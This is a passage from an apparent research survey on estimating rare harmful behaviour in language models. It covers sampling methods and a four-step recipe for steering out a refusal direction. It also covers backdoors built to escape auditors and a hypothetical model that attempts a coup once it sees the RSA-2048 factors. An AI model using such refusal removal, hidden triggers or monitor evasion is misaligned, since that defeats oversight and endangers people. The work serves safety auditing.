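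That error can be misleading. Suppose 99 other chains begin with a different first turn, and each also has a probability of one in a million. The true catastrophe probability is then one in ten thousand. Favoring the known chain roughly halves the chance of the others, so 1,000 runs have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Otherwise, the estimate is around one in a million, a hundred times too low, and the mistake can't be detected from the samples. The estimator is still correct on average because the rare runs that follow another chain raise the estimate enormously.

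Another method copies promising runs without changing the model's probabilities. It starts 10,000 runs, keeps the hundred or so that take the first turn, and replaces each with 100 copies that each carry a hundredth of its weight. The copies continue, and those that take the second turn are copied in the same way. About a hundred runs then complete the chain, and the estimate has a typical error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need more than 30 million runs to match it.

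*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind. At regular intervals, the method groups the partly written responses, gives each group about the same number of continuations, and weights the continuations to preserve each group's total probability. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but its reliability depends heavily on which grouping is used.

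They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt for which about 1.2 in 100,000 completions were toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples and was repeated 40 times. When they formed the groups at random, 91% of the estimates were zero, which is worse than the roughly 84% expected from plain sampling. When they grouped responses by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later, only 3% of the estimates were zero, and the average estimate was within about 4% of the reference. The standard deviation of the estimates was still larger than the probability itself.

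The toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling by the paper's measure of efficiency, although it seldom gave zero. A few words into a story, the score is a poor predictor of how the story will end.

Exponential reweighting also works on completions. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often another of these story-writing models writes text that is very hard to read. Their random walk cuts a completion at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result based on its readability score. They ran the walk at several values of s and combined the samples.

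They reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did, with about as many generated tokens. The distribution was strongly non-Gaussian. The least readable completions often repeated a syllable dozens of times, but the model assigned them high probabilities, in contrast to the pattern in ordinary stories. This is close to a rare mode that nobody planted. The values in the far tail are less certain, and some might change substantially with longer runs.

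### A deliberately less safe version of the model

For harmful answers, a natural choice of q is a version of the same model with weaker safeguards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why one answer per request isn't enough. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to trick them, and counted the requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

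| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they built the less safe model in four steps:

1. Average the activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction r that is associated with refusing.
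2. While the model writes, replace each activation vector h with h − λ(r·h)r. At λ = 1 this removes the refusal direction completely, and smaller values remove part of it.
3. Keep the result close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after a certain number of tokens.
4. Try many settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one that best matches the original model's own harmful answers.

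Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴.

The comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. They also had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request rose from zero to 14% under a different rephrasing. Direct sampling supports the high figures. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, the worst rephrasing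 raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has checked a figure as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take trillions of samples.

Liu and colleagues tested the steered-model method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate, averaging five estimates for each prompt.

| Type of request | Reference | Steered model | Grouping and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
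| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Neither method is really necessary at these fairly high probabilities. A single set of 1,024 ordinary samples would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%, while the steered model's averages were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Steering is therefore worth using only if it does better than ordinary sampling on rarer behavior.

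A steered model also favors the harmful behavior that the steering vector represents. Liu and colleagues set up each method to find highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of a broader event that was about seven times as likely. The methods that had learned to favor the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. A method that copies runs of the unmodified model had errors of about 1% to 2% when it used internal activations at first, and 14% when it used only the toxicity score. A developer who steers a model toward answering harmful requests may likewise learn little about a mode in which it sabotages code.

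Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to reasoning models but have not tested it. Long responses make this difficult because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 1,000 tokens, the variance of the weights is about 11 times their squared mean. After 10,000 tokens, it is about 70 billion times, and a few responses would dominate any sample. Switching back to the original model early prevents this, since later tokens then have a ratio of 1. But the altered model can then influence only the beginning, so a rare behavior that starts late in a long chain of reasoning might stay as rare as before.

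### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An estimate for one prompt doesn't show what will happen across millions of them. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rephrased requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they took F directly from the observed values, so the formula gives zero for any τ above the largest value seen. A nonzero estimate there requires an assumption about the tail.

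*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, makes one. For each test prompt it takes the elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the behavior, and converts it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, gives some reason to expect this for many distributions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

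Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 3/4. By the straight-line rule, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst in ten thousand is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, and for the worst in a million it is about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be calculated in a single run of the model. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that fits a Gaussian to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation, and so predicts the tail from the first two cumulants.

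| | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the frequency of high-risk prompts, from 100 test prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |

The last two rows concern how often a prompt's p exceeds a threshold that almost no test prompt reached. With ten times as much data, the Gaussian forecast's error grew from about 2,000-fold to about 11,000-fold. More test prompts give more precise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but these describe typical prompts, and a forecast based on them can still be wrong about extreme ones.

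The straight-line forecast can also fail, because it depends on only ten values, which may not yet show how the extreme tail behaves. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, with prompts from the same source. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also misses a trigger that no test prompt resembles.

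Evaluators can choose the prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) convert random Gaussian numbers into strings of tokens, which defines the distribution exactly. They then raise a severity threshold in stages, each time generating new prompts near those that passed. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each stage, six stages reach behavior with a probability of one in a million. The method doesn't need the model's weights, so they could use it to estimate the probability of excessively long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates changed substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues don't present them as rates to expect in deployment.

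### When the search has no direction

All methods that search for the rare behavior need a measure of progress toward it. Suppose a six-digit code in the prompt triggers the mode, so a random code has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. If each correct digit raises the score by 1, exponential reweighting with s = 4 makes each digit correct 86% of the time and all six correct in 40% of draws. A search could also find the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 tries.

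If the score is instead 1 for the full code and 0 for everything else, reweighting with s = 13.8 would still give the mode a share of one half, so a suitable distribution exists. But drawing from it would require finding the code first. A random walk gets a score of 0 at every step until it reaches the code, so the score can't guide it, and the search takes half a million tries on average. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a property that is almost always zero with a smoother one that correlates with it.

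A smoother property isn't always available. For example, strings similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoors that Souly and colleagues trained. Staged thresholds have the same weakness, because they need intermediate levels of severity.

Gradients may not help either. The earlier gate, max(Z − 5, 0), is zero for every Z below 5, so on ordinary inputs the gradient through it is also zero and doesn't reveal that the gate exists.

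Someone who knows about the gate can reweight by its input Z instead of the model's output. With s = 5, the gate opens on half of all draws, and 1,000 draws are enough to estimate its true probability of opening, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, with a typical error of about 8%. Z rises gradually even while the gate is closed, so it shows progress that the output does not. The search then depends on being told which of the network's many units to watch, and an attacker may be able to build a trigger check in which no unit gives such a signal.

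## Recognizing modes that no efficient method can find

Some rare modes may be impossible for any efficient method to detect, whatever statistics it tracks. In other cases, nobody can find an input that triggers the mode, but its probability is easy to calculate.

### Logical formulas

In the Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal, Mark Xu imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of conditions like those in the earlier example, and each condition holds if at least one of its three variables has the specified value. Xu's example has three conditions on five variables. Of the 32 possible inputs, 20 satisfy the formula, so the catastrophe probability on random inputs is 62.5%. Treating the conditions as independent gives (7/8)³, or 67%.

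With 200 variables, nobody can check all the inputs, and there is probably no efficient method that works for every formula. An algorithm that could always estimate the probability to within a factor of two would have to return zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so it would also decide whether a solution exists, which is NP-hard. Sampling avoids this obstacle only because its error is absolute, and it can't distinguish 10⁻⁶⁰ from zero.

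If someone chose the formula at random, treating the conditions as independent still gives exactly the right average, because any fixed input satisfies each random condition with probability 7/8, independently of the others. The probability that it satisfies all C conditions is therefore (7/8)ᶜ. With 200 variables and 1,200 conditions, this average is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰. At most about four in ten billion such formulas have any solution, so the model is almost certainly harmless.

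Suppose someone picks a secret input and keeps only the random conditions that it satisfies. The formula then has at least one solution, so a random input satisfies it with probability at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. This is more than two billion times the average for random formulas. The probability is still negligible, but anyone who knows the secret input can cause the catastrophe at will.

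Each condition specifies three values, which have eight possible combinations. The selection removes the combination in which all three differ from the secret input. In the remaining seven, 12 of the 21 values agree with the secret input, or 57% instead of 50%. An estimator could detect the resulting bias in individual variables.

The proposal describes two corrections for patterns of this kind. One treats the conditions as independent only among inputs with the same number of true variables. Suppose a formula has 100 conditions on 20 variables, and every specified value is "true". Assuming full independence again gives an estimated probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ that all the conditions hold. The correction raises this to 2.1%, because inputs with mostly true variables tend to satisfy all the conditions. The other correction makes a separate estimate from each variable's balance and combines these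 estimates by linear regression. It has a lower average error, but it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A more careful selector could defeat both corrections by keeping only conditions in which exactly one or three of the specified values agree with the secret. Half of all values then agree, and pairs of values within a condition show no pattern either. But the number of agreements in each condition is now known to be odd, which gives a linear equation about the secret input. Linear algebra can solve 1,200 such equations in moments. So low-order statistics can completely miss a structure that another efficient method recovers.

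Alignment Research Center researchers reported in 2025 that they could improve on the simple average for random formulas, estimating an individual formula's probability as accurately as sampling does with similar computation. Their method goes through the conditions one at a time and keeps a low-degree polynomial approximation of the result. Its guarantee concerns absolute error, so it doesn't solve the problem of tiny probabilities, and it doesn't cover formulas that someone selected.

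### Hash functions

A hash function is the opposite case from a selected formula. Suppose a model misbehaves when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with a certain number of zero bits. With 20 zeros, the probability is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a search finds a trigger after about a million tries. With 100 zeros, the probability is 8 × 10⁻³¹, and no feasible search will find one. Both probabilities are equally easy to estimate, because each additional zero halves the probability.

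An estimate of this kind can be sensible even when the true probability may be zero. If the inputs are 256 bits long and the hash behaves like a random function, no input produces about 37% of possible hashes. For a particular hash, the Alignment Research Center's estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is still right on average, and nobody knows an efficient way to improve on it. The estimate is easy because SHA-256 has no known pattern that would make some outputs much more common than others, whereas a formula or a trained network might have one.

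Someone who can inspect the model's internals may not need to know the probability of the rare behavior. In the talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton hopes that white-box methods could find the branch that checks the hash and remove it. Removing the branch doesn't require knowing any input that activates it.

### One hidden direction

A mode can also be hard to find because nobody knows which direction it lies in. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) proves limits on a broad class of algorithms that search for such a direction.

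Suppose an auditor must distinguish two distributions of n-dimensional vectors, such as the activations of a layer. One is a standard Gaussian. The other is Gaussian in every direction except one random direction v, along which it follows another distribution A, such as a bulk with a separate mode.

An auditor using a *statistical query* algorithm can ask for the average of any function with values between −1 and 1, but can't see individual samples. The answer may be wrong by up to τ, and each query can depend on earlier answers. These algorithms include methods based on moments, searches for the direction of greatest variance, and many standard ways to fit mixtures. Answering one query to within τ takes about 1/τ² real samples.

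Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, proved a stronger version. Let A have the same first d moments as a Gaussian, where d is even and at most n^λ/log n for some λ between 0 and 1. For any c between 0 and (1 − λ)/4, and for large enough n, a statistical query algorithm that succeeds with probability 2/3 must do at least one of two things:

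- make a query with τ no larger than a constant times n^(−((1 − λ)/4 − c)d), where the constant depends on d
- make a number of queries that is exponential in some power of n

When d is small compared with n, both λ and c can be close to zero, so the required accuracy is roughly n^(−d/4). The theorem also covers moments that match only approximately, but the required accuracy is then lower. The factor of 1/4 in the exponent is the best possible in general, because in one case a single query with accuracy n^(−(d+2)/4) is enough.

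For a layer of 4,096 neurons, ignoring constant factors, the requirement looks like this.

| Moments that match | Required accuracy τ | Samples needed to answer one such query |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 million |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 69 billion |
| 8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

These figures only illustrate the growth, since the theorem doesn't say whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for it to apply.

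Finding the mode is hard because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. If the auditor looks along a direction u whose cosine with v is t, they see A scaled down by t and blurred with Gaussian noise, and the k-th cumulant is multiplied by tᵏ. At t = 1/64, which is typical for 4,096 dimensions, a difference that first appears in the fifth cumulant shrinks by a factor of about a billion. A query that would reveal a mode along one direction therefore reveals almost nothing about a mode along most others. The auditor could instead compare the whole tensor of moments of order d + 1, but that requires estimating essentially all of its n^(d+1) entries.

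The 2024 version matters for distant modes because it doesn't depend on the chi-squared distance between A and a Gaussian. The 2017 theorem weakened as that distance grew, and the distance gives enormous weight to outputs that a Gaussian almost never produces. For the standard mode, with a weight of one in a million and a separation of 10, the distance is about 3 × 10³¹, which makes the 2017 limit useless.

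Distant modes can match many moments. The 2024 paper cites a construction that places a fraction α of the probability in a Gaussian whose distance from the center is proportional to α^(−1/d). The rest of the distribution compensates so that the first d moments match exactly. This is the same scaling as in the formula for the order at which a mode's shift reaches 1. For α = 10⁻⁶ and d = 6, α^(−1/d) is 10.

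For a mode this rare, an auditor working from samples is limited first by how many they have. Adding the mode to an unchanged bulk changes the answer to any query by at most two in a million, even if the auditor knows the direction. The new theorem is more informative about modes that are common in the data, such as a poisoned 5% of a training set. The mode may then supply thousands of samples, but if its low-order moments match, methods of this class may still be unable to find it efficiently. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues depended on the poisoned images raising the variance.

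### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how fast an algorithm can find the direction, but the samples may still contain enough information to find it. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that simple algorithms for the learning problems in the 2017 paper need close to the fewest possible samples but take exponential time.

Some efficient algorithms also fall outside the class. If A takes only discrete values, lattice basis reduction can find the direction with a number of samples proportional to n, however many moments match. It relies on exact arithmetic structure, as linear algebra did with the carefully selected formula, and ordinary activations are unlikely to be that regular. Diakonikolas and colleagues add that two other prominent families of algorithms, sum-of-squares methods and low-degree polynomial tests, have the same limitation as statistical queries.

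Most importantly for neural networks, the theorem's auditor has no access to weights. A gate that responds to activations along v may have v as its vector of incoming weights. If the next layer has 4,096 neurons, an auditor who can read the weights could test 4,096 candidate directions instead of searching an exponential number. Training might spread the direction over many neurons, which would make the search harder by an amount the theorem doesn't bound.

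Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, even when the auditor has the full weights.

### A model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Matolcsi regards low probability estimation as extremely hard and possibly impossible. One example in the critique, from Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. The model could check proposed factors with certainty by multiplying them. Testers can't produce the factors today, but more powerful computers will probably find them eventually.

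Suppose the factors are 1,024 bits long and testers put random primes of that length into their prompts. Each prime has about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe probability on this distribution would be negligible, and if the catastrophe detector gave just one false alarm in a trillion runs, that probability would be undetectable. Training the model to lower the estimate would therefore hardly change its plan.

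The Alignment Research Center accepts that such a case requires more than ordinary test distributions. It wants adversarial training to use distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. One example is a distribution over prompts that contain two whole numbers above 1 whose product is RSA-2048. This description is precise, although nobody can write down one such prompt. An estimator that analyzed the model's check could deduce, without the factors, that the product always matches on this distribution, so the catastrophe probability would be close to one.

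But someone, or some optimization procedure, would have to find that distribution first. The number RSA-2048 might be visible in the weights, or the model might be able to compute or recall it in a way that is hard to recognize. Other signals have no simple description. For example, the 2024 proposal mentions a model that predicts what the future will look like from "arcane sociological principles".

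Matolcsi also doubts that testers could describe broad distributions containing only realistic prompts, or guess which distributions would trigger dangerous behavior when they can't name a single dangerous prompt. If the estimator has flaws, training a model to lower its estimates could teach the model to exploit them. And if the model can search the internet, the estimate has to account for what the model will find there. A faster algorithm for a fixed distribution wouldn't resolve these practical objections.

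### Knowing as much as the model

The Center replies that an estimate only has to use information available to the model or to the process that trained it. If the model contains information that it will probably receive a certain input, the estimate should account for that. If training selected a dangerous formula, the estimator should receive, as advice, the information behind that selection.

This standard works better for some of the cases above than for others.

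| Case | Who has the relevant information | What an estimate that met the standard would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random formula | Nobody | The average probability, which is the best available guess |
| Formula selected during training | The training process | The mode, given advice from training |
| Model waiting for RSA-2048 | The model, which expects the factors to appear | The risk, if the estimator can use that expectation |
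| Trigger from poisoned documents | Training sees the trigger, but only the attacker knows when it will be used | The branch, but not how often it will open |
| Backdoor from an outside supplier | The supplier | Possibly nothing, if the buyer has only the weights |

The RSA-2048 case shows how much the standard could change an estimate. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that the factors will appear in at least one request over the next ten years. At ten million requests a day, that is 36.5 billion requests, so a 50% chance of a single appearance corresponds to an average rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per request. This rate is nearly 300 orders of magnitude above the estimate for random primes, and it means an even chance of catastrophe over the deployment.

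Matolcsi sees extracting that 50% as essentially the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it may otherwise withhold. A model could also carry out the plan without any such expectation. If poisoned data had trained it to misbehave on seeing the factors, it might have no estimate of when they would appear. The estimator could then meet the standard and still be badly wrong about the risk.

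The standard is also much less useful to someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier than to a developer who has observed all of its training. With the undetectable backdoors, for example, the supplier has a key that the buyer can't efficiently recover.

### What the 2026 results change

The 2026 results on random networks show that an estimator can beat sampling when the weights are random. This supports the part of the argument about random formulas and makes it more plausible for neural networks. The results don't show how to handle weights selected by training or an adversary, and they don't weaken any of the hardness results. They also don't give an estimator a way to determine what a model predicts will happen.

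In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, Christiano bases the Center's plan on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The modes in this section are mainly a problem for the second bet. An undetectable backdoor has a simple explanation for anyone who holds the key, but an auditor without the key may have no efficient way to find it.

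There is little evidence on the second bet so far. In the post's comments, Christiano says the Center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks and that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the approach fails, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

Success could also make it less important to anticipate the trigger. Christiano suggests using an estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of the model's current situation would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. In the RSA-2048 case, the warning could come when the model received the factors, even if every earlier estimate had been close to zero. But the warning would have to come before the model had done serious harm, and this approach would miss a takeover that left nothing for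 an investigation to find.
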